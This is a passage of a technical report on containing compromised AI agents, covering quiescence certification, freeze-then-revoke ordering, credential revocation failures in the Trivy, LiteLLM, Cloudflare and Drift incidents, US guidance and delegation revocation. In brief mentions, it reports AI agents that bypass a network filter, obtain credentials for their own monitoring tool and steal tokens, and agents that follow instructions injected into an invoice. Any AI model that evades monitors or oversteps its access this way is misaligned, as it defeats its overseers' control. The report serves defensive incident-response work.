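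Step 4 accounts for messages in transit, which separate reports from each service could miss. The agent's tool server could report that it has nothing to send and then send a payment order. The payment service could report that it has received nothing just before the order arrives. Both reports would be true when made, but the payment would still go through. The protocol matches messages by ID instead of counting them, because one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out in a count.

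The verdict is "quiescent" only if all required evidence is present and nothing remains open. It is "not quiescent" if there is proof of a live task, an unaccounted-for message or an action accepted after a barrier. Without such proof, the verdict is "indeterminate" if evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory. A timeout never changes "not quiescent" or "indeterminate" to "quiescent".

An action submitted earlier can still take effect after a system is certified as quiescent, because a barrier applies at a provider's last authority check. For example, the invoice agent submitted a payment at 13:50 for execution at 02:00. If the payment service checks the agent's authority again at 02:00, the barrier stops the payment. If its last check was at 13:50, the protocol requires a receipt for the order but lets the payment go through. The company would then have a valid certificate of quiescence,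 but someone would still need to cancel the payment.

### The tests and their assumptions

Zhu and Wang tested the protocol in 17 cases on a local system, using harmless records in place of real actions. In the central comparison, a worker process scheduled an action before the controller intervened. The worker then acknowledged a cancellation but attempted the action anyway.

| What the controller did | Runs | What happened to the late action |
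|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Cancelled the task and made the root cut | 1 | Accepted |
| Also installed a barrier | 2 | Rejected in both |
| Installed a barrier, then restarted the ledger | 1 | Rejected |
| Installed a barrier while another process still held the old state | 1 | Rejected |

The worker had scheduled the action before any intervention, so the barrier accounts for the difference. The other cases included missing evidence, messages in transit and shared work. All 17 produced the expected outcome. A separately written checker gave the same result for all 17 and rejected all 44 records that Zhu and Wang had altered to hide a violation or break the rules.

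However, Zhu and Wang designed the protocol, the cases and the checker, so 17 out of 17 is evidence that the software follows its design, but it doesn't measure how often real shutdowns would succeed. The tests used no cloud service, payment provider or live credential.

The protocol also depends on 11 assumptions. Nine are there to prevent a false verdict of "quiescent", and they amount to the following:

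- All new authority passes through the ledger, and nobody can forge the ledger's records or the providers' evidence.
- The ledger and the barriers survive crashes, and generation numbers never go back down.
- Every task, credential and message carries a record of the authority it relies on.
- The list of services is complete.
- Every provider can install a barrier and can list what it accepted beforehand.
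- Every message has a unique ID and one recorded ending.
- Moving a job to a different authority happens in a single step.

The other two assumptions are that providers eventually respond and that the remaining work is finite. The protocol needs them only to finish. If a provider never responds, the verdict stays "indeterminate".

The invoice agent's stolen signing key would violate the first assumption. A thief can sign tokens without using the ledger and could write generation 8 into them. The company would have to withdraw the key from the payment services before the protocol's guarantee could hold there.

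The assumption about barriers is the hardest to meet today, because it requires cooperation from every provider. Zhu and Wang note that an MCP task's status, an OAuth revocation and a queue's receipts each provide only part of the necessary evidence. A real shutdown involving several outside services would probably end as "indeterminate". Responders can still use the three verdicts in their own records by marking each credential as refused, still working or unknown, and treating "unknown" as unfinished work.

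### Stopping, revoking or freezing first

Terminating the process first is fast and gives the agent no chance to react, but it destroys any evidence in the process's memory. That memory may show what an intruder told the agent to do and where the agent sent its credentials. It may also hold the only copy of an access token that responders need to revoke. A copy of the disk, such as the one METR kept after the theft of its model key, preserves files but usually not memory.

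If responders revoke credentials while the process is still running, the agent can keep its open connections and look for other credentials. Revocation also alerts any intruder who is watching that somebody has noticed. Revoking first is the right choice when a company cannot reach the process, as happened to Hugging Face in July 2026, but otherwise it needlessly gives the agent more time to act.

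Freezing the process avoids most of these problems. Container software can pause a program without ending it, which stops execution but keeps the program's memory in place. Responders also cut the container's network, in case somebody resumes the program by mistake. One person can then copy the memory while others revoke the credentials. Cutting the network alone would be weaker, because an agent that is still running could delete local logs.

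Freezing has drawbacks. A frozen program cannot answer an orchestrator's health checks, so the orchestrator may kill it and start a replacement. Responders have to suspend automatic restarts first, and they should know in advance how to do that without deleting the container. A frozen program may also hold a lock on a database that other programs need. An intruder who controls the host machine can resume the container, in which case responders should isolate the whole machine from outside. Like termination, freezing has no effect on copied credentials, queued jobs or programs on other machines.

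None of these approaches keeps the response secret, because an intruder connected to the container will notice when it goes silent. Security teams sometimes watch an intruder quietly to find all the ways in before closing any of them, which is unwise with an agent that holds a payment key because it can act faster than people can interpret what they see. The danger lasts from the first step an intruder can notice until the issuing credentials stop working, so it is better to shorten that interval by preparing the revocation commands before freezing anything, provided this takes only a minute or two.

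Responders often take longer to decide to act than to carry out the action. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got around the company's network filter to question an outside chatbot. Staff received an alert within 15 minutes but needed two and a half hours to stop the run, according to Clubic's *OpenAI dévoile Control Room pour surveiller ses tests d’IA*. OpenAI expects its teams to pause flagged activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Participants at a May 2026 NIST workshop warned that agent failures may develop faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

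Another reason to begin with the freeze is that it is easy to undo. A company can therefore let its monitoring software freeze an agent automatically and leave a person to decide whether to continue. A false alarm would then delay some invoices. Letting the same software revoke a signing key would be much riskier, because a false alarm could cut off every program that uses the key.

### A default order

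For most compromises, responders should work in this order:

1. **Freeze the process and isolate it.** Include other copies of the agent and any programs it started elsewhere.
2. **Stop issuance.** Suspend everything that supplies the agent with new credentials, such as a rotation job or a SPIRE registration entry.
3. **Revoke issuing credentials.** Begin with signing keys, because a thief can use them without contacting the issuer.
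4. **Revoke derived credentials and sessions.** Begin with the ones whose revocation takes longest to reach the verifiers. Close open connections, cancel queued jobs and remove accounts that the agent created.
5. **Terminate the process** once someone has copied its memory and disk.
6. **Verify** that each old credential fails, and search again for anything created during the response.
7. **Reissue credentials to a clean system** that responders have built from trusted software, after fixing the weakness that led to the compromise.

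Responders should stop issuance before revoking credentials, because an automatic rotation job might otherwise deliver a new secret ID two minutes after they destroy the old one. They should revoke credentials that can issue others before the credentials derived from them, to satisfy the condition *t*B ≥ *t*A + *d*A. If a search in step 6 finds a credential that did not exist earlier, something can still create credentials, and responders have to return to step 3.

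Responders can terminate the process this late only because they have already frozen it. If they cannot freeze it, they should kill it at the start and accept the loss of its memory. They should also finish revoking the old credentials before issuing new ones. If the two steps overlap, the intruder could obtain the new credentials, a danger the next section illustrates with the compromise of the security scanner Trivy.

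Some situations call for a different order. If a derived credential is being used to move money, a responder should disable it immediately while a colleague deals with the issuing credentials. An agent that controls machinery may have to bring the machinery to a safe state before anyone freezes the software. A small team may have a provider whose emergency button revokes everything at once, and pressing it is better than following a list. The default order is based on how the credentials work, because the published tests compare individual mechanisms and not whole response sequences.

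### The invoice agent minute by minute

Suppose one responder starts at 14:00, follows this order and needs two minutes for each action. These timings, like the agent's other numbers, are hypothetical.

| Time | Action |
|---|---|
| 14:00 | Freeze the container and cut its network |
| 14:02 | Suspend the jobs that deliver new secret IDs and certificates |
| 14:04 | Publish a key set without the stolen signing key's public half |
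| 14:06 | Destroy the secret ID |
| 14:08 | Revoke the agent's login tokens |
| 14:10 | Revoke the certificate and publish a new revocation list |
| 14:12 | Disable the LLM API key |
| 14:14 | Load the new list into the accounting system and close connections that used the certificate |
| 14:20 | Search for payments, accounts and sessions created with the stolen credentials |

The responder revokes the login tokens before the certificate because anyone who has a token can use it to obtain other secrets, which makes it an issuing credential too. If the responder skipped the step at 14:14, an intruder could stay connected to the accounting system until 15:40, by the formula in the previous section.

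Responders wait until 14:20 to search because the payment services may trust their stored copy of the signing key until 14:19. A search at 14:10 could find nothing, and the thief could then schedule a payment at 14:15.

The next table compares this response with two others. In the first, the company kills the container at 14:00 and does nothing else. In the second, the responder takes the same steps as in this response but revokes the signing key last, which moves all the other revocations two minutes earlier.

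| What a thief with copies can do | Killed at 14:00, nothing revoked | Default order | Signing key last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the secrets manager | No end | 14:08 | 14:06 |
| Forge tokens for the payment services | No end | 14:19 | 14:29 |
| Use the accounting system | 15:00 the next day | 14:14 | 14:12 |
| Call the hosted model | No end | 14:13 | 14:11 |

If responders only kill the container, the certificate expires on its own, but the other three kinds of access have no end date. Full revocation ends all four by 14:19. If the team leaves the agent running during the 30 minutes that OpenAI allows for checking an alarm, the check takes longer than the whole revocation.

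Revoking the signing key last gives the thief ten more minutes to forge payment tokens. At about 160 actions an hour, the average rate Hugging Face reconstructed from the July attack, that is enough time for about 27 more actions. Each could be a payment order that stays in effect after the key is revoked. Searching for these orders at 14:20 would also be too early, because new ones could arrive until 14:29.

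In practice, the delay could be much longer than ten minutes. A manager may want to approve the withdrawal of the signing key because other programs use it. If the approval comes at 17:00, the thief can forge tokens until 17:15, more than three hours after the frozen container revealed the response. During that time, the responder could correctly report that three of the four credentials no longer worked. It is better to decide who may withdraw the signing key, and on what evidence, before an incident.

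### US guidance and the AI Kill Switch Act

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents get out of control. They are mainly for organisations that train or test advanced agents. The title, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, uses "super intelligence" because an executive order told agencies to write that instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov.

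The agencies want each organisation to have a policy for shutting agents down after unintended activity, after a control fails, and when a monitor goes offline or someone tampers with it, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The condition about monitors is sensible because a shutdown should not depend only on a monitor that an agent can switch off. In July, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's own monitoring tool.

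Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?* recommends that administrators stop the agent automatically and, in serious cases, also suspend the training or testing of similar agents. They should preserve the model's weights (the file that contains what it has learned), saved versions from its training, and logs that nobody can alter. They should also disable the passwords and access keys that the agent may have used, rebuild the affected systems from verified versions, and look for anything the agent left behind so that it could return.

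The agencies therefore advise revoking credentials, but Clubic does not report whether responders should stop the agent or disable its keys first. A Russian news summary, *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026), lists isolating the affected systems and revoking credentials among the response steps. It also reports that the agencies do not prioritise any of their five stages over the others. The advice to preserve evidence does favour freezing a process before ending it. Responders should also read "may have used" broadly, because a key that the agent copied but has not yet tried will not appear in logs of key use.

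The Vanguard USA reports that before restarting agents, organisations should check that monitoring, logging, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work. OpenAI's agents reached the internet again in July within about a day of the evaluations resuming, which supports this advice.

The agencies define "control incident" more narrowly than this report uses "compromised". Their definition covers significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed, so it leaves out an agent that follows malicious instructions hidden in an invoice, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains. The distinction is useful for reporting and investigation, but at 14:00 the invoice company does not know which kind of incident it has, and the containment steps are the same for both.

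In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga makes the more practical criticism that the practices recommend monitoring the model, the software around it, the host machine and the network, but leave out identities, OAuth permissions and API tokens. A security company has a commercial interest in pointing out such gaps, but this one is real. When someone uses the invoice agent's copied certificate from an outside machine, the connection appears in the accounting system's logs, but monitors on the agent's own host don't record it.

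NIST's report on the May workshop lists credential revocation among the areas that need more attention, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Participants observed that isolating a single machine may not contain an agent with access to many services. MeriTalk reports that NIST also plans to revise its general incident response guide to cover AI.

The proposed *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) would make shutdown compulsory in some cases. Representative Ted Lieu introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would require AI companies to be able to stop a model from running, suspend or end users' access to it, and shut it down. The bill would apply to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue from systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop.

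After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order such a company to act. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity data, notify operators and users where feasible, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would then check compliance, for example through an audit or inspection. Violating an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

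The bill does not mention credentials, API keys, tokens or certificates. Ending users' access to a model would presumably stop their LLM API keys from working with it, but it would not affect the credentials an agent holds for other companies' systems. If the invoice agent's model provider received an order at 14:00, it could shut the model down within minutes and truthfully confirm the shutdown. The copied certificate would still open the accounting system, and the signing key would still produce valid payment tokens. The required notice to operators might prompt the invoice company to revoke the certificate and key, but the bill would not require it to.

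## What goes wrong when only some credentials are revoked?

Partial revocation leaves at least one credential usable, or at least one verifier that still accepts a revoked credential (a later section covers verifiers). The best-documented recent case began with Trivy, a free program from Aqua Security that scans software for known vulnerabilities. The attackers took over an ordinary automation account rather than an AI agent, but the account's credentials worked the same way as an agent's.

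### The stolen token and the first rotation

Aqua builds Trivy with GitHub Actions, which runs a project's automated jobs, called workflows. GitHub stores the project's secrets and passes them to the workflows that need them. In late February 2026, attackers exploited a misconfiguration in this setup and stole a privileged access token, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). *20 Days Later* (Proulx, 2026) identifies the token as belonging to aqua-bot, an account that at least 33 workflows relied on. OpenSourceMalware, a site that tracks malicious software packages, reports that an AI agent stole the token.

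Proulx infers that Aqua replaced that token quickly, because a scheduled job began failing around 06:08 UTC on 28 February, failed six times in a row and worked again at 18:06 on 1 March. The replacement therefore seems to have broken some of Aqua's own automation for up to 36 hours. But Snyk, a security company, reports that the attackers used the token to delete old Trivy releases and also took other credentials from the build system. Aqua disclosed the incident on 1 March and rotated its credentials over the next few days.

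### How an old token can expose its replacement

The attackers returned on 19 March, and Aqua has given two explanations. In its blog post, Aqua attributes their return to a credential rotation that was "not fully comprehensive", which left them with credentials that still worked. In its advisory, published as GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), Aqua attributes it to a rotation that was not atomic, so the attackers "could have" used a token that was still valid to copy the new secrets as Aqua introduced them.

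In the first explanation, Aqua missed a credential. The second could have happened even if Aqua eventually replaced every credential on its list. GitHub does not show anyone the value of a stored secret, but a workflow receives the value when it runs. Someone whose token can change a workflow can therefore make it send the secrets elsewhere. Suppose an attacker has copied two such tokens, A and B:

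1. On Monday, responders revoke A and store its replacement, A2, in GitHub.
2. On Tuesday, the attacker uses B to add a workflow that sends out A2.
3. On Wednesday, responders revoke B and store its replacement, B2.
4. On Thursday, the attacker uses A2 to obtain B2.

The responders have now revoked both stolen tokens, and the attacker has both new ones.

The aqua-bot account provides some evidence for this explanation. The attackers used the account again on 19 March, almost three weeks after Aqua had apparently replaced its stolen token, so they probably had either the new token or another credential for the account. Proulx wrote the next day that how they got back in was an open question. Microsoft (2026) and OpenSourceMalware state as fact that the attackers kept access from the first incident, which matches Aqua's blog post. Nobody has established that the attackers read the replacement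 secrets. Robert (2026), a blogger who followed the case, complains that Aqua has not disclosed how many credentials it missed or why.

### The attacks of 19 and 22 March

At about 17:43 UTC on 19 March, the attackers began publishing a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. They also tampered with trivy-action, a component that runs Trivy inside other projects' workflows. Users select a version of trivy-action by its label, and the attackers redirected 76 of the 77 labels to code that stole credentials. More than 10,000 workflows referred to trivy-action. The malicious code ran before the normal scan, so users still saw the results they expected.

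Aqua Security reports that it contained the attack at about 20:38, but according to its advisory, trivy-action remained malicious until about 05:40 the next morning. The attackers also used aqua-bot to delete the online discussion where people were coordinating their response to the February theft. Responders should coordinate somewhere the compromised credentials cannot reach.

On 22 March the attackers put two more malicious versions on Docker Hub, a public library of container images. They had compromised Aqua's Docker Hub credentials separately, so they did not need GitHub. They may have taken these credentials on 19 March, when they hijacked a release workflow that used Docker Hub credentials, but the advisory does not cover how they got them.

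The same day, the attackers made 44 of Aqua's internal repositories public. OpenSourceMalware (2026) concludes with "high confidence" that they used another automation account's token. They had tested the token seven hours earlier by creating and deleting a branch in one of Aqua's public repositories. An alert on that account might have given Aqua most of those seven hours to revoke the token.

The project eventually invalidated every credential it had issued before the reset and gradually resumed normal operation (itaysk, 2026, *Trivy Security incident 2026-03-19 conclusion*). The attackers could no longer use the credentials Aqua did revoke, so Robert goes too far when he argues that a botched rotation is worse than none. But he is right about the false assurance, because Aqua and its users believed for 18 days that the incident was over.

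### From Trivy to LiteLLM

On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, someone published a malicious version of LiteLLM, the LLM gateway, on PyPI, the public index from which developers install Python packages. A second malicious version followed soon afterwards. PyPI quarantined both after about 40 minutes.

In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), trace the attack to Trivy. Their build system scanned LiteLLM with Trivy without fixing the version, and kept long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM in environment variables that the scanner could read. They believe that a malicious version of Trivy copied these credentials, which the attackers then used to publish their own versions of LiteLLM.

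The link to Trivy is plausible but not proven. Dholakia and Jaff call it their "present understanding". LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives Trivy as the believed origin in its summary, but later states only that the two incidents "may be linked". The malicious Trivy was designed to steal this kind of credential, and the dates fit, but neither account identifies the scan in which the credentials were stolen. LiteLLM hired the security company Mandiant to confirm the source. If Trivy was the source, the stolen publishing credentials were still valid on 24 March, up to five days after the theft.

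The malicious LiteLLM versions searched for environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords. LiteLLM told affected users to treat all API keys on their systems as compromised. A gateway holds the API keys for its model providers, often in environment variables, so a company that ran an affected gateway should assume that the attackers have all of those keys. If the gateway's administrator key was also exposed, the attackers could have used it to create new agent keys.

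Companies that used LiteLLM's official container image were not affected, because the image pins its package versions. Others may have installed a malicious version without choosing LiteLLM, since some AI agent frameworks and MCP servers install it automatically. LiteLLM does not say how many keys were stolen.

### A credential missing from the inventory

Responders cannot revoke a credential they don't know about, and they may leave one active because they think it doesn't matter. In October 2023, attackers broke into the support system of Okta, Cloudflare's login provider, and obtained Cloudflare credentials. Cloudflare replaced thousands of credentials but missed one service token and three service accounts. It explained in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* that it had mistakenly believed these four were unused.

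In November 2023, an attacker used credentials that Cloudflare had not revoked to enter its internal wiki, bug database and source code system. Cloudflare detected the intrusion on 23 November and afterwards rotated more than 5,000 production credentials. A credential that none of the company's programs use still works for a thief, and it is the easiest kind to revoke because nothing depends on it.

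The remedy is to build the inventory from the issuers' records. For the invoice agent, responders would get lists of every valid credential connected with the agent from the secrets manager, the model provider and the company's CA, and compare them with the agent's configuration. They would have missed any credential that appears only in an issuer's list. They would need to search separately for credentials that the agent passed to sub-agents or other companies.

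When responders can't tell whether a credential leaked, they should assume that it did. Dholakia and Jaff also deleted or rotated credentials "adjacent" to the affected ones. Aqua would have benefited from doing the same in February. Proulx found that Aqua had never replaced a software-signing key from 2019, which the build system wrote to disk unencrypted during the malicious release of 19 March.

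### A surviving issuing credential

Revoking other credentials achieves little if a credential that can create new ones survives, or if an intruder has already used it to create more. On 19 March, a thief stole an AWS key that gave control over several of the European Commission's AWS accounts. The thief used it to search for more secrets and create a new access key for an existing user, according to CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions. Help Net Security's *Trivy supply chain attack enabled European Commission cloud breach* (2026) reports that CERT-EU and the Commission blame Trivy because the Commission was using a compromised version at the time, and because the date and the misuse of AWS credentials fit the Trivy attack.

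Deleting the stolen AWS key would not have cancelled the new key. The thief attached the new key to an existing user, so a responder looking for unfamiliar accounts would not have found it. Responders have to revoke the issuing credential, then use the issuer's logs to find everything created with it since the theft. The Commission's security team detected the breach on 24 March, so its search had to go back at least five days. Responders who search only from the first alert may miss the earliest credentials the intruder created.

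### New secrets readable through old credentials

Responders can prevent the sequence with tokens A and B by waiting to store any replacements until the old credentials have stopped working. Suppose they revoke old credential *i* at time *t*ᵢ and it stops working after a further delay *d*ᵢ. A replacement stored at time *s* is safe from the old credentials only if

*s* ≥ max(*t*ᵢ + *d*ᵢ),

where the maximum covers every old credential that can read the store, directly or by changing a program that reads it. In the example, responders stored A2 on Monday, but B worked until Wednesday.

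The invoice company could make the same mistake within minutes. Suppose a responder destroys the secret ID at 14:06 but overlooks a login token that is valid until 14:59. At 14:15 the responder saves a new LLM API key in the secrets manager, and the intruder uses the token to read it. Revoking the token at 14:20 would not protect the new key, because the intruder already has it, so the responder would have to replace the key again.

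If responders cannot revoke every old credential before services need new ones, they can put the new ones in a separate store that the old credentials don't give access to. They also have to check the machines that will receive the new credentials. The malicious version of Trivy installed a program on developers' computers that kept running and contacted an outside server for more code. If a developer saved a new credential on one of those computers before removing the program, the attackers might have been able to take it.

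### Automation that reissues what was revoked

Companies use software to keep systems in a specified state, and that software can undo a revocation. For example, a tool may check every 30 minutes which SSH keys a server accepts. If a responder deletes a stolen key from the server at 14:00 but not from the tool's configuration, the tool may put it back at 14:30. The thief can then log in again with the same key.

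A provider replacing a revoked API key usually generates a new value, so the old copy stays useless, but a compromised agent may still receive the new key. Restoring a backup can also reactivate a revoked credential if the saved database still lists it as valid.

Responders should remove the credential from both the system and the configuration the automation reads. If they don't know where that configuration is, they should pause the automation first. They should also test the old credential after the automation's next run, since a test at 14:05 in the SSH example would have been misleading.

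### Revoking too much

Broad revocation avoids many of these failures, but it can stop legitimate work. The Apache Software Foundation's *Initial Report on Trivy Security Incident* (2026) describes a similarly broad measure applied to workflow components rather than credentials. The foundation disabled a whole class of third-party components, although only a small number of its open-source projects used Trivy in their workflows. This could break builds in projects with no connection to Trivy. LiteLLM also paused its releases and published no new version until 30 March.

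Responders can also lock themselves out. Suppose the invoice company's administrators log in to its servers with certificates from the same CA as the agent's. A responder fears that the intruder has the CA's private key, and so removes the CA from every server's list of trusted authorities. The servers now reject the responder's certificate, so nobody can log in to install the new CA.

A company needs an emergency account that does not depend on the systems it may have to shut off. It should keep the account's credentials where no agent can read them and test them regularly. Responders should also try a broad revocation on one server before applying it to the rest, if the trial takes no more than a few minutes.

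### When an outage costs less than residual access

When responders only suspect a theft, they have to compare the cost of an outage with the damage that an intruder could do while they prepare a smoother replacement. Let *K* be the cost of the outage, *D* the loss if an intruder uses the credential during the delay, and *p* the probability that this happens. Immediate revocation is cheaper on average if

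*p* > *K*/*D*.

Suppose the invoice company needs three hours to replace a credential without interrupting anyone. The figures below are hypothetical, except for the loss from the first LLM API key, which is based on the rate of about $1,700 an hour from the stolen Gemini key described earlier.

| Credential | Outage if revoked now (*K*) | Loss in three hours if misused (*D*) | Revoke now if misuse is more likely than |
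|---|---|---|---|
| Secret ID used only by the invoice agent | $200 | $20,000 | 1% |
| Signing key shared by 40 programs | $6,000 | $50,000 | 12% |
| LLM API key shared with customer service | $3,000 | $5,100 | 59% |
| The same LLM API key with a $100 spending limit | $3,000 | $100 | Never |

Revoking the signing key causes the largest outage, yet the company should do it on fairly weak evidence. With the spending limit in place, the company can wait for an orderly replacement of the LLM API key even if the theft is certain, provided that the key gives access only to the model. Real estimates of *D* will be rough, and they will often be too low for credentials that can issue others, because the intruder can use the delay to create new credentials that remain valid afterwards.

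The formula also depends on whose losses the company counts. Aqua's release automation kept running in early March and published a normal version of Trivy on 3 March, probably while Aqua was still rotating credentials. Stopping all releases and revoking every credential at once might have delayed that version by a few days. Aqua would have borne most of the losses from that delay, while much of the damage from the attackers' return fell on Trivy's users, including the European Commission and probably LiteLLM. The delay would have been minor compared with that damage. A company whose software runs inside other companies' systems should include those companies' losses in *D*, even though it will not have to pay for most of them.

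## What if sub-agents or other companies hold the credentials?

An agent can delegate part of its authority to a sub-agent, which can then pass some of it on. South warns that these chains lack clear mechanisms for narrowing permissions at each step. After a compromise, responders have to work out which sub-agents depended on the compromised agent and which also have authority from elsewhere.

Suppose the invoice company's finance director authorises two agents, the invoice agent and a purchasing agent. Both use a supplier agent, which maintains the supplier records. The supplier agent in turn uses a bank-check agent at another company to confirm account numbers. Authority reaches the bank-check agent along two paths:

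- finance director → invoice agent → supplier agent → bank-check agent
- finance director → purchasing agent → supplier agent → bank-check agent

At 14:00 the company discovers that the invoice agent is compromised. If responders revoke everything below it, they cut off the supplier agent and the bank-check agent, and the purchasing department can no longer add a supplier. Delegation from the purchasing agent, which nobody suspects, would have been enough to authorise both agents.

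Leaving the supplier agent alone is also risky. Suppose the invoice agent gave it a token for changing suppliers' bank details, while the purchasing agent only lets it read records. If responders don't act against the supplier agent because its delegation from the purchasing agent is still valid, it keeps the token and can keep changing bank details. It may also still be acting on false instructions that the invoice agent sent at 13:55.

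In *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, Zhu and Wang (2026) describe a similar problem among agents that copy or replace themselves. Someone revokes an agent's authority while one of its descendants is offline, and a later descendant presents a stored grant that still looks valid. Under their rule, a descendant may continue only after it receives new authority from a source independent of the revoked one.

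The invoice company could apply that rule by pausing the supplier agent, cancelling everything it received from the invoice agent and discarding the work that agent had sent it. Responders would then restart it with new credentials under the purchasing agent's authority. Purchasing would stop for a few minutes, which is a minor disruption after a compromise. If the company were only ending a project, it could withdraw the invoice agent's delegation and leave the supplier agent running.

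### Revoking one link with VERA

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a way to revoke a single delegation, or link, in such a graph. They treat an agent as authorised if at least one unbroken path of valid links leads to it from a trusted starting point, such as the finance director. Let *G* be the graph, *R* the set of links to revoke and reach(*G*) the set of agents with at least one such path. The agents that should lose authority are

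reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ *R*),

where the backslash means "without". In other words, a program lists the authorised agents, removes the revoked links, lists the authorised agents again and compares the two lists. In the example, this gives different results from two simpler methods: revoking everything below the link, and doing the same but only within the company.

| Link revoked | Should lose authority | Everything below the link | Everything below it inside the company |
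|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent → supplier agent | Nobody | Supplier and bank-check agents | Supplier agent |
| Finance director → invoice agent | Invoice agent | Invoice, supplier and bank-check agents | Invoice and supplier agents |
| Both links into the supplier agent | Supplier and bank-check agents | Supplier and bank-check agents | Supplier agent |

Responders have to apply the rule to one permission at a time. In a graph for the permission to change bank details, the purchasing agent has no link to the supplier agent, so revoking the invoice agent's link removes that permission.

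A program can also go wrong when it revokes several links at once, which responders are especially likely to do during an incident. Suppose two links into the supplier agent are being revoked. If the program checks the effect of removing each one separately, the other link keeps the agent authorised each time, so the program revokes no agents. It has to remove both links before checking which agents are still authorised. Liu and colleagues tested 39,991 sets of two to four links in random graphs, and the separate calculation missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

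The bank-check agent's company cannot see the invoice company's records, so VERA gives it evidence that it can check alone:

1. When one agent delegates to another, the delegating agent's company signs the link. The receiving agent's company adds it to a signed list of the delegations that agent has accepted.
2. To withdraw the link, the delegating company signs a revocation naming it and adds the revocation to a log. Anyone who has seen the newer log can detect an attempt to substitute an older one.
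3. The company revoking the link sends a proof of who has lost authority. For every agent that keeps its authority, the proof contains one path of unrevoked links. For every agent that loses it, the proof contains the full signed list of accepted delegations, so nobody can hide a surviving one.
4. The other company checks the signatures with public keys it already holds. It also compares the proof with a signed list of all authorised agents, which prevents anyone from leaving an agent out.

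Liu and colleagues tested VERA on 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, one of the agent frameworks that Khan studied, and ran each one 20 times. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent received authority from more than one other agent. They then simulated 1,960 withdrawals, each of a single link. Revoking everything below the link gave the right result in 35.7% of cases, and revoking only within one company did so in 49%. The second method failed in all 880 cases where an agent at another company should have lost authority.

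VERA was right every time, which is unsurprising because its own rule defines the right answer. The failure rates of the simpler methods are more informative, although they come from workflows that Liu and colleagues designed. The team also extracted 47 graphs from 28 published LangGraph applications. Only 18 of the graphs had no loops and could be tested. In those 18, revoking everything below a link gave the wrong result for 54.9% of the links.

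The calculations are fast enough for an incident. With 2,000 agents, checking a proof took a median of about half a second, and a company checks it once, when the revocation arrives, rather than on every tool call.

VERA assumes that one valid path is enough. If an action needs approval from both the finance director and the purchasing department, losing either approval should end the permission to act, so the formula would have to change. VERA also does not deliver the revocation notice. If the notice takes ten minutes to reach the bank-check agent's company, and the company's systems keep using a stored answer for another five, an agent that acts ten times a minute could take 150 more actions. VERA also cannot help if the invoice agent gave the supplier agent a copy of its own API key, because the service that accepts the key cannot tell which agent is using it.

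### Who could revoke Drift's tokens

Responders have less control when the credential belongs to another company. For example, OpenAI could not revoke the Hugging Face user tokens that its agents found in a public dataset. A larger case began in August 2025 with Drift, an AI chat agent made by the sales software company Salesloft. Companies put Drift on their websites to talk to potential customers, and many gave it OAuth tokens for their accounts at Salesforce, where they keep customer records.

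The attackers stole the tokens from Salesloft's systems, so they did not have to manipulate the chat agent. Salesloft's *Trust Center* reports that the attackers had access to the company's GitHub account from March to June 2025, then entered Drift's AWS environment and took the tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of the attack, dates the thefts from Salesforce from 8 August to at least 18 August. The attackers searched the stolen data for passwords, AWS keys and other credentials. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

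On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. They could do this for every customer at once because Salesforce had issued the tokens. By then, the attackers had taken much of what they wanted. Cloudflare (2025) reports that on 17 August the attackers copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes.

Salesloft said in a notice on 20 August that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected, according to IT Brew (2025). It asked the others to reconnect, which would have given Drift new tokens. Mandiant, which investigated for Salesloft, later said the intrusion ended on 5 September. None of these accounts reports that the attackers took any of the new tokens, but Salesloft asked customers to reconnect before it knew how far the intrusion went.

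The notice was also wrong about who was affected. On 27 August, Salesloft said that all Drift integrations could be affected, according to Sophos (2025). The next day, Google confirmed that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift Email, a separate integration. They had used them on 9 August to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked the tokens, disabled the integration and advised Drift customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. The email tokens therefore seem to have stayed valid for 19 days after their first known misuse, and for eight days after the Salesforce tokens were revoked.

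Drift also held API keys that customers had created at other services. Salesloft rotated the central client keys that Drift used to identify itself to services, and said this invalidated all the affected OAuth tokens. The rotation did not affect the API keys, so Salesloft told customers to revoke those at each service. It also asked the companies running those services to revoke the keys without waiting.

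| Credential | Who could cancel it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Drift's tokens for Salesforce | Salesforce and Salesloft for everyone, or each customer for its own account | 20 August for everyone |
| Drift Email's tokens for Google Workspace | Google | Announced 28 August |
| API keys for other services | Each customer, or the service that issued the key | Varied |
| Cloudflare API tokens in stolen support cases | Cloudflare | By 29 August |
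| Other companies' credentials in those cases | Their owners or issuers | Varied; Cloudflare warned its customers on 2 September |

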